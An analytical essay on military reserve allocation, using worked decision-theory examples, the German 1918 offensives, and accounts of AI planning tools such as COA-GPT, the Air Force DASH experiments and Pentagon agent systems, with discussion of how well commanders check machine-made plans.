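Opponents draw conclusions from large movements, too. In July 1918 the German army attacked across the Marne and feinted toward Paris to draw French reserves out of Flanders. The historian David Zabecki recounts in a 2015 HistoryNet article that the Germans never intended to attack the city, but the French government began preparing to evacuate it. In a crisis short of war, a brigade driving toward a border could cause similar alarm, even if its commander only wanted it closer to a weak sector. An allocation program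 that counts only travel time and combat power does not account for how an opponent might interpret a move unless someone adds a term for it.

### The value of deciding late

The two-task example from the northern formation can show the value of a reserve. In the same illustrative numbers, the column is worth 10 and the jammer 6, and each of three groups has a 0.5 chance of success at either task. The best plan that uses all three groups at once has an expected loss of 5.5. Suppose the formation instead sends one group to each task and holds the third until it knows the results.

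| Result of the first two attacks | Chance | Third group | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 0.25 | Stays in reserve | 0 |
| Only the attack on the jammer succeeds | 0.25 | Attacks the column | 5 |
| Only the attack on the column succeeds | 0.25 | Attacks the jammer | 3 |
| Both fail | 0.25 | Attacks the column | 11 |

The average is 4.75, so holding one group back lowers the expected loss by 0.75 without adding force. The gain comes from not sending a second group against a column that the first has already stopped. In a quarter of cases the formation also ends with an unused group, which the calculation values at zero.

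Delay usually has a price, because the column moves on and its crews are now alert. If the late group's chance of success is $q$, the expected loss is

$$8 - 6.5q,$$

which is below 5.5 as long as $q$ is above about 0.385. The late group can therefore lose almost a quarter of its effectiveness before waiting stops paying. If the brigade can cross only when both the column and the jammer are out of action, the case for waiting is stronger. The chance of disabling both rises from 37.5 to 50 percent, and waiting pays as long as $q$ is above 0.25.

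All of this depends on learning the results. A drone that destroys itself in the attack may not report whether it hit anything. If the formation learns nothing, its best choice is to send the third group against the column anyway. This is the original plan with a later and probably weaker attack.

### Waiting for a report

At corps level, the larger uncertainty is often where the enemy will strike. In another illustration with invented numbers, the main attack comes in sector A with probability 0.6 and otherwise in sector B. A reserve sent at once to the right sector holds it with probability 0.9, and one that arrives there late holds it with probability 0.8. If the reserve goes to the wrong sector, the attacked sector holds with probability 0.3.

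Committing to A now gives

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.66.$$

The commander could instead wait for a reconnaissance report and send the reserve wherever the report places the attack. If the report is right with probability $r$, whichever sector the enemy has chosen, the chance of holding is

$$0.8r + 0.3(1-r) = 0.3 + 0.5r.$$

If the report is right 85 percent of the time, waiting gives 0.725 and is the better choice. The break-even reliability is 72 percent. If enemy deception cuts reliability to 60 percent, waiting gives 0.60 and the report is worthless, because a commander would do equally well by waiting and then sending the reserve to A without reading it.

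A report is dangerous when its reliability has fallen without anyone noticing. Planning software that still uses the 85 percent reliability from last month's exercises will display a value of 0.725 for waiting and recommend it, but the commander will actually get 0.60, which is less than committing at once would give. More computing power won't correct this error, so the staff has to ask how often such reports have been right against this enemy, who is trying to make them wrong.

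Whether to wait also depends on how effective a late reserve would be. Even with an 85 percent reliable report, waiting is the better choice only if a late reserve has a probability above about 0.72 of holding the right sector. A program that recommends waiting should therefore show both break-even figures, so that a commander who distrusts one of the inputs can see how wrong it would have to be to change the decision.

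### When the enemy responds

The example treats the enemy's choice as a fixed probability, but a real opponent may watch the brigade leave for A and attack B instead, which lowers the chance of holding to 0.3. If the opponent can't see the move, a commander who had to commit at once could choose the sector by coin toss and hold with probability 0.6 wherever the attack came. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. Few commanders would defend a random choice to an inquiry, but the enemy can't predict it. Keeping the brigade uncommitted also hides the choice, and it lets the commander continue collecting information.

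Most research on force allocation in game theory builds on the Colonel Blotto game, in which two commanders divide fixed forces among several battlefields at the same time and the larger force wins each one. In a variant called General Lotto, each side has to stay within its total forces only on average. *Strategically revealing intentions in General Lotto games* (2021) examines when a player should openly commit forces before the opponent decides. Only the stronger side can gain from this, and only by placing more on a battlefield than the opponent's entire force, so that the opponent gives it up. The battlefield must also be valuable enough, which for a side with twice the opponent's forces means worth more than half of everything at stake. The corps commander, with one brigade for a ninety-kilometre front, is unlikely to be in that position.

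*A General Lotto game with asymmetric budget uncertainty* (2021) models a chain of command in which a commander divides costly resources between two subordinates who face separate opponents, and may randomise the division. Other studies model bluffing. The review *Game Theory in defence applications* (2021) describes one that analyses two legends about Chinese generals who deceived the enemy through their behaviour alone. An enemy can similarly deceive an algorithm that infers intentions from visible movements.

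Most of these games end after one round, but campaigns don't. In *Dynamic Operational Planning in Warfare*, McCarthy, Dahan and White (2024) model a whole campaign as a stochastic game, in which both sides choose repeatedly and chance decides each battle. Their invented country, Isthia, has 22 objectives, including a canal, two mountain passes and the airspace. Each side's air, ground and maritime commanders may each attack or reinforce one objective per turn, provided their side controls every objective on the route to it. Holding one objective can improve a side's odds at others.

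The results show how strongly sectors depend on one another. In one scenario, the invader's ground commander attacks the southern pass about 91 percent of the time and the northern part of the canal otherwise. When Isthia's allies train its infantry to defend the passes and add an aircraft squadron, the invader switches almost entirely to the canal. McCarthy and colleagues also compare two starting positions that differ by three objectives. Without those three, Isthia is worse off by 0.8 in a single turn but by 10.44 over the whole campaign, in which later turns count for less. A program that valued each sector by its immediate worth would badly underrate those objectives.

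The model is attractive because it is fast. A campaign wargame often takes weeks to produce one plan, and a combat simulation takes months to set up and then tests one plan at a time. The model's game has over four million possible combinations of control, but McCarthy and colleagues prove that many of them cannot arise under sensible play, so it can be solved on an ordinary computer.

Its treatment of reserves is much weaker. The model records only who controls each objective, so reinforcements need no travel time, units never wear out, and a commander can reverse any commitment after one turn, reinforcing the pass in one turn and the canal in the next. Both sides always know who holds what, and human experts have to supply the probabilities for each battle. The model can help a staff see how sectors interact, but it leaves out most of what makes the brigade decision hard.

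### The German reserves in March 1918

By early 1918 Russia had left the war and few American troops had reached France, so Germany had a short time to win. Erich Ludendorff, who in practice directed the German army, planned Operation Michael to break the British front, turn north-west and press the British against the Channel. The Seventeenth Army in the north and the Second in the centre had the main task. The Eighteenth, under General Hutier in the south, was essentially to protect the flank from the French.

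According to *1918 and the Emergence of Operational Art* (Ydstebø, 2021), Ludendorff accepted Hutier's suggestion to turn the supporting attack into a main attack of its own less than a week before the offensive began. On 21 March the northern attack met the strongest resistance and the southern one went better. That evening Ludendorff began to move divisions of the General Reserve south to Hutier, where the front was weak, and away from the sector where the objective lay (Lorris Beverelli, *The Importance of the Operational Level*, The Strategy Bridge, 2019). By 23 March the three armies were advancing in diverging directions.

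Much of the British army's supplies passed through the railway junction at Amiens, about 60 kilometres behind the front. Ludendorff made it an objective only on 26 March, and for only one of his three armies, while he sent the others elsewhere. By then the German infantry had outrun its artillery and supplies, and fresh reserves were running short. The offensive took more ground than any earlier one on the Western Front, but it ended in early April without taking Amiens, and Germany had suffered 239,000 casualties.

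In *The German 1918 Offensives* (2006), Zabecki attributes the failure of this offensive and the next to the army's neglect of the vulnerable British rail system. Ydstebø relies heavily on Zabecki's study but finds his verdict on Ludendorff too harsh and objects that he judges the Germans by modern American doctrine. Ydstebø agrees with the historian Robert Foley that Ludendorff wanted above all to restore a war of movement, in which commanders exploit chances as they appear. The southern push also nearly succeeded. By the evening of 25 March it had separated the British from the French, but two French armies were already arriving. Beverelli adds that the Allies had nearly 60 divisions in reserve and excellent railways, so the Germans might have failed even if they had used their reserves better.

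Even so, Ludendorff sent his reserves where the front gave way, and he had few left when he finally named an objective that mattered. He did the same in May during Operation Blücher, a diversion meant to draw French reserves away from the north, where he planned the decisive attack. Blücher advanced so fast that he committed five divisions meant for the northern attack, while the French reserves stayed where they were.

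Reversing a commitment late can mean abandoning the planned attack, as the German high command did in July. German heavy artillery was already moving north for the postponed main attack when the French struck in the south on 18 July. Ludendorff had just assured a planning conference that the enemy could not have combat-ready reserves there. The high command halted most of the transfers within hours. It pulled seven divisions out of the northern attack force over the next few days and, on 20 July, cancelled the attack.

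The Allies had trouble with their reserves too. They had agreed in principle on a general reserve but were still arguing over who would control it when the Germans attacked in March. The British and French commanders therefore moved their own reserves by mutual agreement. On 25 March French intelligence reported that no attack was coming in Champagne, so General Pétain released more divisions. His decision resembles the example of waiting for a report, but here the report was correct.

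### An allocation algorithm in Ludendorff's place

Armies teach officers to reinforce success. In a U.S. Army Infantry School paper, Captain Howard Mitchell argues that commanders who commit the reserve to make up for a failure often ruin otherwise sound operations. The German assault troops of 1918 also reinforced success. This works well for a company, because almost any gap in a trench line leads toward the company's objective. Ludendorff applied the same rule to whole armies and reinforced a gap in the south that led away from the Channel.

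An algorithm that assigns groups to tasks could easily do the same. Suppose that one more division raises the chance of a breakthrough by 0.6 in the south and by 0.2 in the north. The algorithm will send the division south unless a northern breakthrough is worth more than three times as much as a southern one. If its designers measured value in kilometres gained, which is tempting because kilometres are easy to count, it would have reproduced Ludendorff's choice on the first evening and every evening after.

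With a higher value on the north, the system would have kept to the plan better than Ludendorff did, because good news wouldn't have changed a fixed value. But it might also have kept sending divisions against defences that were holding. Fixing the value decides in advance whether the plan should change if the main attack stalls, and the right decision isn't obvious. Ludendorff could hardly have supplied the value anyway. His army group commanders had criticised him for setting no objectives beyond the first fighting. He disliked even the word "operation" and reportedly said, "We'll cut a hole. The rest will follow."

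Daily replanning makes the drift harder to notice. Each evening the program would start from the current positions and find a sensible move for the next day, and after five days the armies could be facing in the wrong direction. A simple safeguard would be to show the commander what share of the reserve has gone to each sector so far, next to the share in the original plan.

The southern breakthrough in the hypothetical corps creates similar pressure to commit the brigade. Wilcox and Metcalf, drawing on the historian Lawrence Freedman, ask what happens when a tactical initiative in effect replaces the operational goals a force was given. The southern formation may be cut off if the brigade doesn't help it, but sending the brigade would leave the corps fighting a southern campaign that nobody chose. German commanders in 1914 sometimes exceeded their orders out of ambition, and a machine rewarded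 for gaining ground would behave in much the same way, even though it has no ambition.

Auctioning the brigade among the formations would make this worse, because each would calculate its bid from its own sector. The southern formation would probably win, and the northern one, cut off by jamming, couldn't bid at all. Formations can reasonably report what they would do with the brigade and what will happen without it, but a headquarters has to compare those reports and consider what the silence in the north might mean.

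### Machines and troops in reserve

A reserve of drones is easier to risk than a brigade because losing it means losing equipment rather than people. Watson notes in *German Spring Offensives 1918* that the German army's fittest and best-trained soldiers died in disproportionate numbers in those offensives. Factory production could not replace them before the Allied counterattacks. The lower risk to people is useful when a commander only needs to test a suspicion, but it also removes a reason for restraint. A government that would hesitate to move soldiers toward a disputed border might send uncrewed vehicles there with less thought, and the other side would still see a military force approaching.

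Uncrewed aircraft can arrive quickly. The U.S. Army lists them among the forces that can close a gap until ground troops arrive, or control ground for a limited time where a commander doesn't want to commit troops "irrevocably". But they can't hold a town overnight, and weather and maintenance can ground them. Armchair General therefore recommends also keeping a ground force in reserve. Uncrewed ground vehicles lack the aircraft's speed advantage because they use the same roads as tanks.

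How easily a commander can reverse a decision to commit a reserve depends on the type of machine. A drone that dives on its target is used up in the attack, while one that carries bombs can turn back if it has enough battery left and can still receive the order. Under jamming, an uncrewed reserve may therefore be harder to recall than a tank battalion, whose officers can judge for themselves that the situation has changed.

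Machines of one type tend to fail together. If jamming cuts off one formation's communications, a reserve with the same radios and software may lose contact in the same place. Troops working from maps and spoken orders are less vulnerable to jamming, although they are slower and their lives are at risk.

In the corps example, a machine reserve is probably best used to improve the decision about the brigade. A few aircraft sent north could make the report more reliable by finding out whether the formation there still exists. Others could slow the attacker and so reduce the harm from a late arrival. In the two-sector illustration, if slowing the attacker raised a late reserve's chance of holding the right sector from 0.8 to 0.85, the report would need to be right only about 65 percent of the time, instead of 72, for waiting to be the better choice.

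### Three ways to release a reserve

Under the most automated arrangement, the commander sets aside a pool, for example sixty attack drones, and lets software send them where it calculates the greatest need. The software can keep releasing drones at night, during a crisis elsewhere and, if some of it runs forward with the formations, after the link to headquarters has failed. It can also handle small, frequent decisions that no human staff could keep up with. However, twelve releases of five drones may each look trivial but together empty the pool, perhaps into whichever sector sends the most reports. An enemy who works out what triggers a release can stage minor attacks to cause one. And if the software may refill the pool from other formations, it is moving operational forces under a tactical permission.

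Software can instead recommend a release that a human orders. The program does the calculations, and the commander considers factors missing from its data. The commander's review adds minutes, which matter little for a force as slow to move as the brigade. The arrangement fails if the commander approves recommendations out of habit. A screen that shows only "south, 0.725" gives the commander little to do but accept or reject it. A recommendation is more useful if it includes the sector the release would expose, the assumed reliability of the latest report, and the time when turning back will become impractical.

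When humans make the whole decision to release reserves, someone has to form a view of the battle and defend it, and the enemy has no release algorithm to manipulate. However, the process is slow, and a staff that uses it for every small release will soon have no time for major ones. It also doesn't guarantee better judgement. Ludendorff committed his reserves to the wrong sector and dismissed accurate warnings because they didn't fit his plan.

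Pritchard (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Operational Art*, proposes the term "grip" for the relationship between a commander and AI, which varies with how much autonomy the machine has and how far it takes over human roles. He wants commanders to be able to change their grip during operations. For reserves, the size and reversibility of the move seem a better guide to how much autonomy to allow than the quality of the software. Software can automatically replace a lost scout or release a few drones from a pool it is not allowed to refill. The brigade is different because whoever sends it south also decides how much the corps is willing to lose in the north, which none of the calculations above determines.

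## How AI drafts and compares operational plans

The calculations about the reserve brigade started from a list of sectors, probabilities and values. In practice, officers have to work out such a list for themselves from the order sent by the headquarters above, conflicting intelligence reports, and what their own units say they can do. Planning software now does parts of this work, so some of the numbers behind a recommendation to send the brigade south may come from a program that read the order and the reports hours earlier.

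In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) match an AI method to each planning step in U.S. Army doctrine. They work for South Korea's defence ministry, a university and the state defence research agency. They have not tested their design, and their worked example is a battalion attacking a hill, but a corps staff follows the same steps.

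### Turning orders into tasks

The five standard parts of a military order cover the situation, the mission, how to carry it out, supplies, and command and communications. Because an order is text, Park and colleagues use a language model to analyze it. The model extracts the tasks stated by the higher headquarters, their purpose, and constraints such as a river across the line of advance. It also proposes implied tasks, which the order leaves out but the mission requires. In their example, an order to secure an objective implies securing the road to it.

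An officer can check a stated task against the order in a minute, but a missing implied task is harder to notice because the order doesn't mention it. If the corps has orders to hold the river line, its most urgent implied task is probably to find out whether the silent northern formation still exists. Park and colleagues think extracting tasks needs more precision than any other step, since a mistake carries into every plan that follows. The commander therefore has to supply a personal reading of the mission, and the staff checks the extracted list against it.

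### Mapping an enemy that nobody fully sees

The software also needs a map of the terrain and the enemy. In Park and colleagues' design, vision models process pictures and video, language models process written and spoken reports, and recurrent neural networks process continuous sequences of data. Simple rules are enough to define the area of operations, and existing digital maps supply the layers for roads, rivers and high ground.

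A generative model then estimates the positions of enemy units that nobody has spotted. Its developers train it on the enemy's doctrine, which might place command posts on high ground along the main axis of attack and artillery on the far side of hills. The model fits this pattern to the real terrain and confirmed sightings. The map shows observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines.

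An enemy who knows what the model expects can put a decoy headquarters on the hill where the model would predict a real one. The distinction between observed units, drawn with solid lines, and guesses, drawn with dashed lines, may also be lost in the next step. If the simulator receives only a list of positions, it treats a guess about an artillery battalion the same way as a battalion that a drone filmed an hour ago. An intelligence officer has to decide which guesses the plan may depend on.

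### Generating courses of action

Software can generate candidate plans in at least three ways. A search program works through combinations of units and tasks and keeps those that score best under a formula, as the assignment methods for autonomous formations do. A reinforcement learning program is trained in repeated simulated battles, where it learns which actions raise its score. A language model writes plans from instructions in ordinary language, so it doesn't need a scoring formula or simulated battles.

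In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) of the U.S. Army's research laboratory compared a language model against reinforcement learning and a human expert. They used a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, in which 16 friendly units had to cross a river by its four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The language model, GPT-4 Turbo, received the mission, a description of the terrain, the position of every unit on both sides and a few sentences of doctrine. Within seconds it wrote a plan with a name, a short explanation and one command for each unit.

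A person could then ask for changes. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers always made the same two requests. The first told the model to send both aviation units against the enemy's aircraft. The second told it to have only the scouts take one of the bridges and to split the other ground units into two groups to attack the enemy's artillery. The language model needed no training for the scenario, whereas the best earlier program learned from 112,000 simulated battles and would have needed retraining for new terrain or new forces.

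The model's instructions required a command for every friendly unit, and the permitted commands did not include waiting in reserve. A programmer could add that command in minutes, but until then the software would commit the corps's brigade in every plan. A commander comparing five plans might not notice that none of them kept a reserve.

### Simulating and scoring the plans

The next step is to run each plan in a simulation. Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of their system and ran each plan ten times. The score rose by ten points for every unit that crossed a bridge and every enemy unit destroyed, and fell by ten for every friendly unit that died or retreated over a bridge. The best version's average score was 3.4 percent lower than that of a human expert, who played 15 times with a mouse and keyboard.

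The language model's plans also lost more friendly units than the expert or the other programs did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because each unit followed a single command from start to finish, while the expert and the other programs could keep adjusting. The scoring also did little to discourage losses, since a unit that crosses a bridge, destroys one enemy unit and then dies still earns ten points overall. A commander with only one brigade in reserve might well prefer a plan with a lower score and fewer losses.

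The simulated enemy followed a script. Its ground units went to fixed positions at the crossings and fired at whatever came within range, so it never created the surprises that commanders keep reserves for. Goecks and Waytowich listed an enemy with its own intentions as future work.

Park and colleagues want a more demanding simulation that learns from doctrine, past battles and plans that officers have picked in tactical discussions. At the operational level, it would divide the ground into squares or hexagons and show each unit as a symbol with a combat power number, because modelling every vehicle in a theatre is impractical. This is reasonable for a unit whose condition the staff knows, but the northern formation would also have a number, even though nobody at headquarters knows whether it still exists.

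Their design tests each friendly plan against the enemy's most likely course of action, which tends to undervalue reserves. In the earlier illustration with two sectors, waiting for the reconnaissance report was the better choice. A simulator that tested only the likelier attack, on sector A, would recommend moving the reserve to A at once, because it would estimate a 0.9 chance of holding if the reserve moved and a 0.725 chance if it waited. A staff can avoid this mistake by running every plan against several enemy plans and weighting the results, but someone has to supply the weights.

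Armed forces expect simulation to take much less work. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports a senior Air Force official's statement on 30 November 2026 that AI would transform military wargames in the coming years. Building a scenario has traditionally taken specialists weeks of coding. Scale AI's planning agents can do it in hours, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises promotional material for them. If that holds in practice, staffs will have little reason to test a plan against only one enemy.

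### Choosing, writing and revising the plan

The commander then receives a comparison of the plans by chance of success, expected losses and the reliability of those estimates. Park and colleagues want the system to explain how it reached each result and in which phase of the battle a plan gained or lost its advantage. If the southern plan wins only because of the simulator's assumption that the north would hold, the commander can then see and question that assumption. Park and colleagues leave the final decision to a human commander because lives depend on it.

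Once the commander has chosen, a language model can write the order in the standard format. As new reports come in, the system updates the enemy map and runs the simulations again. A program can replace a plan within seconds, but a brigade on the road cannot change direction that fast. Suppose the brigade has driven south for an hour when new reports tip the recommendation to north by one percentage point. Turning it round would confuse units that have adjusted to the first order, for a gain smaller than the error in the estimates. People therefore have to decide in advance how much better a new plan must be before it replaces the old one.

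### A brigade of the 101st Airborne tries AI tools

The 101st Airborne Division's 3rd Brigade used AI for much of this sequence during a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Three captains on the brigade's staff, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, describe the results for West Point's Modern War Institute.

The staff fed the division's order into an AI tool that listed tasks, constraints and deadlines. Within an hour of receiving the order, the staff sent its battalions a warning order, which lets them start preparing before the full plan exists. The staff then produced three complete operations orders in about 23 hours each. That left the battalions two-thirds of the planning time, as the Army recommends.

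The captains think the most important use of AI was in drafting. Twelve hours into one planning cycle, the lead plans officer stood at a map and talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes while software transcribed him. Half an hour later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's order. The captains explain that planners tend to think aloud, and that details of the commander's intent get lost when someone has to write everything up afterwards. The brigade's executive officer also had a tool generate awkward questions for the staff, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early.

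The tools also made errors in fluent, confident prose. They got unit names wrong, inverted phase lines (lines on the map that units use to coordinate their advance) and invented other control measures with plausible names that were not in the original order. Some march times were wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. In the hypothetical corps, where the brigade can reach the south an hour sooner than the north, an error of that size could eliminate the difference. The section chiefs caught the mistakes because they refused to treat the output as already checked. That requires officers who will not defer to a document because it is polished.

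The plans officer, the commander and the operations officer designed the courses of action by hand at the map, without the software. They decided which attack was decisive, where to concentrate and what the reserve would do. People also remained responsible for setting the commander's intent, authorising fires, accepting risk and signing the order. The rotation therefore did not test machine-designed plans, and its 23-hour figure shows only how quickly a staff can work when machines handle the reading and the paperwork.

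No second brigade planned the same operations without AI for comparison, and the captains are judging their own work because they helped introduce the tools. The tools ran on unclassified, unjammed networks. A brigade is also below the operational level. A corps or theatre staff has to read many more documents, so using AI to extract information would probably save it more time, but its officers know each road and unit less well and might not notice a wrong march time.

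### The Air Force's planning experiments

In experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), the U.S. Air Force has let software generate options and compared the results with those of people. In each round, companies and a team of military programmers build tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control centre. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), the Air Force divides command and control into 52 separate decisions. Each of the 2025 rounds dealt with one of them.

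In the first round, in April 2025, the tools identified which actions were possible, permissible and desirable toward a particular object, from attack to rescue or resupply. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that the battle managers first worked through a scenario without help and then a similar one with the new tools. Practice probably accounts for some of the sevenfold improvement, but hardly for all of it.

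DASH 2, in July 2025, dealt with choosing the best available weapon for a target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives the official results. In DASH 3, in September 2025, the tools had to build a whole sequence of actions, including the refuelling, jamming and reconnaissance that an attack needs (Henley, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*). A larger experiment in May 2026, known as MASH, linked the three functions, using tools from different companies (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*).

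| Round | Speed with the tools | Options with the tools | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Seven times as fast | Three times as many valid ones | Errors on a par with people |
| DASH 2 | Under ten seconds | 30 times as many | On a par with people |
| DASH 3 | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | Several per problem | 97% viable for the best tool, against 48% for people |
| MASH | Five or six tasks in the time of one, by one captain's account | More in the second week than in the first | No figure |

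The reported speed-up in DASH 2 varies by source. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the series, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times as fast as people. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates a factor of about 400 from a general's statement that the software produced ten plans in roughly eight seconds, while the staff produced three in 16 minutes.

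Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 plans for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. The tools ranked these plans based on the commander's intent and the current situation. A commander can use only a few plans and nobody will read 300, so the ranking largely determines which ones people consider.

The general, Robert Claude, added that some of the machines' plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle. One plan proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and the organisers estimated that correcting a single algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. Both figures are plausible for software written in two weeks, and they show how much a result can depend on a fault that a user wouldn't see.

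### What the 97 percent measures

DASH 3 compares the best of several AI tools with people in general, and the official account gives no viability figures for the other tools. Choosing the best tool after scoring tends to overstate its performance. Suppose that seven tools each produce viable plans 85 percent of the time and that the organisers score 30 plans from each. The highest score will average about 93 percent through luck alone. Luck can't explain the gap between 97 percent for the best tool and 48 percent for people, but a typical tool probably scored below 97 percent.

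The people were also at a disadvantage, as Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers chose problems outside the participants' normal training, gave them one hour and kept them under pressure. Most participants knew air operations, but some problems involved ships or electronic warfare, and one airman had only two years of training. Everyone used stand-in data because the real performance data are classified. The people and the programs received the same background material, about twenty pages long, but the people forgot parts of it.

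Wars also produce unfamiliar problems, so good performance on them is valuable. But the company with the best tool had first put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into something its software could use. A headquarters in a fast-moving battle may have nobody free to do that. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

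The DASH 3 simulation largely left out weather, and human controllers announced effects such as a closed airfield. A mistake like planning to use infrared weapons in cloud was therefore less likely to show up than in a real operation, which may account for part of the improvement over DASH 2.

The official account doesn't define "viable and tactically valid". The instructions for COA-GPT list four standard military tests of a plan, some of which the phrase may leave out. A plan is feasible if the force can carry it out with the time, space and resources it has. It is suitable if it accomplishes the mission, and acceptable if the advantage is worth the cost and risk. It must also differ significantly from the other options.

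Software can check much of a plan's feasibility against data on fuel, range and timing, but whether the plan is acceptable depends on what the commander is willing to lose. Sending the reserve brigade south is feasible, and it suits the mission if the gap leads somewhere important, but whether it is acceptable depends on how much would be lost by leaving the north without help. An evaluator could correctly mark both the southern and northern plans as viable.

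A viable course of action is also far from an executable plan. In the Air Force's model, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps toward such a plan. If software performed each step with 97 percent accuracy, the errors were independent and nobody corrected them, only about two-thirds of the plans would be error-free. Errors could accumulate in this way in MASH, which fed the output of one tool into the next. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that the analysis was still under way and early trends showed much faster decisions. An accuracy figure for the whole chain would be more informative than another figure for speed.

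The DASH problems are mostly tactical, such as planning an airstrike, finding new bases for aircraft whose home airfield has come under attack, investigating a strange signal and protecting a disabled ship. In each, the battle manager knows the goal and has to work out how to achieve it. The corps commander has several worthwhile aims but only one brigade, and must decide which aim to neglect. Testing that decision would require sectors that compete for the same forces over several days, an enemy who reacts, and a score that depends on the campaign.

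The latest round has moved some way in this direction. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes scenarios with realistic geography and logistics, and rules of engagement that changed while the crew worked. Ohlund says the experiments now focus on game theory and on ambiguous problems in which people must weigh trade-offs without a perfect answer. The account gives no performance figures. A percentage of valid plans would be less informative for such problems, because experienced officers could disagree about which plans were good.

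The Army has continued to develop COA-GPT. In July 2026 it was part of a large exercise at Fort Irwin in California, where leaders at several echelons could direct the software's agents by drawing on a shared map. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) says planning that once took staffs hours or days will take seconds. It reports no results from the exercise and still calls the system an experimental testbed.

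### Planning agents at the combatant commands

Newer tools have reached the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations across regions. Many of these tools use agents, which are programs that break a task into steps and use other software to carry them out.

In March 2025, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit gave Scale AI a contract for a prototype called Thunderforge, with Indo-Pacific Command and European Command as the first users. Its stated purposes include "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment" (Defense One, 2025). These are operational-level tasks and, unlike the DASH problems, include the kind of choice the corps commander faces. Thunderforge combines Scale AI's agents with Anduril's Lattice software and Microsoft's language models (DefenseScoop, 2025).

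*Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, beSpacific's excerpt of an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, describes agents that examine a war plan in parallel, each for a different military domain, and flag weaknesses that human planners have overlooked. Indo-Pacific Command tried some of these functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025. Criticising a plan is a safer job for software than writing one, because staff can dismiss a foolish objection in a few minutes, while a flaw in a machine-written plan can reach the troops carrying it out.

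Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement, promises a 36 percent cut in strategic and operational planning time. Newsroom America's summary attributes the figure to an unnamed defence research organisation, which found that planning teams completed mission analysis 36 percent faster than control groups, with output of equal or better quality. Using control groups is a better design than comparing times before and after. But mission analysis is only the first planning step. If it takes a quarter of the total time, the whole process would be 9 percent shorter. The result also does not show whether the software allocates forces well.

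In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents for battle management and targeting, with Pacific, Southern and European Commands. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The contractors are Lumbra and Palantir. Palantir's technology also underlies the Maven Smart System, in which a user can pick a target that AI has detected and compare the forces available to strike it (CSIS, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*).

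The Pentagon stresses that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. But commanders can decide only on the options they see. If agents in the hypothetical corps find most of their targets in the south because only the southern formation's sensors are still reporting, the commander will receive many good options there and very few in the north. The corps's effort will then drift south, even if every option is sound and the commander approves each one carefully.

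Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* quotes outsiders who disagree about how reliable such agents are. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, argued in 2025 that a language model performs limited computation for each word it produces, so it must fail on tasks that need more. This objection is weaker for agents than for chatbots, because an agent can pass a hard allocation problem to an optimisation program. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about agents, thinks their speed is real and worries more about a confident agent that runs without records or a responsible human. A Pentagon intelligence security official, who does not work on Agent Network, said that many offices were building their own agents and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

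The three captains from the 101st Airborne write that China and Russia have both prioritized AI for command and control for several years, but don't name a particular system.

At the operational level, software may change routine allocation sooner than campaign design. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that technology specialists sat beside operators at U.S. Transportation Command during the war with Iran and prototyped dozens of applications. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has studied two operational-level processes that AI could speed up: resupplying artillery units with ammunition and planning daily air sorties. For decades, American staffs have taken 72 hours to plan each day's sorties, and CSET suggests that AI would let them reconsider that timeline. A commander could then move air power to a threatened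 sector a day or more sooner, but the staff would have less time to ask whether the sector losing those aircraft can do without them.

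## How well officers check machine-made plans

Most proposals for planning software leave a human to approve the plan, but the approval is useful only if that person can find the plan's faults in the time available. In the corps example, the recommendation to send the brigade south may depend on a wrong march time, an enemy position that a model only estimated, or the assumption that the northern formation is still fighting. If the commander overlooks these faults, the brigade goes to the same place it would have gone without an approval step.

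### Following wrong advice, and rejecting right advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. It leads to errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because no alert appeared. A commander who sends the brigade south on a faulty recommendation makes an error of commission. An error of omission is more likely in the north, because a jammed formation transmits no alerts and a busy staff may stop looking there.

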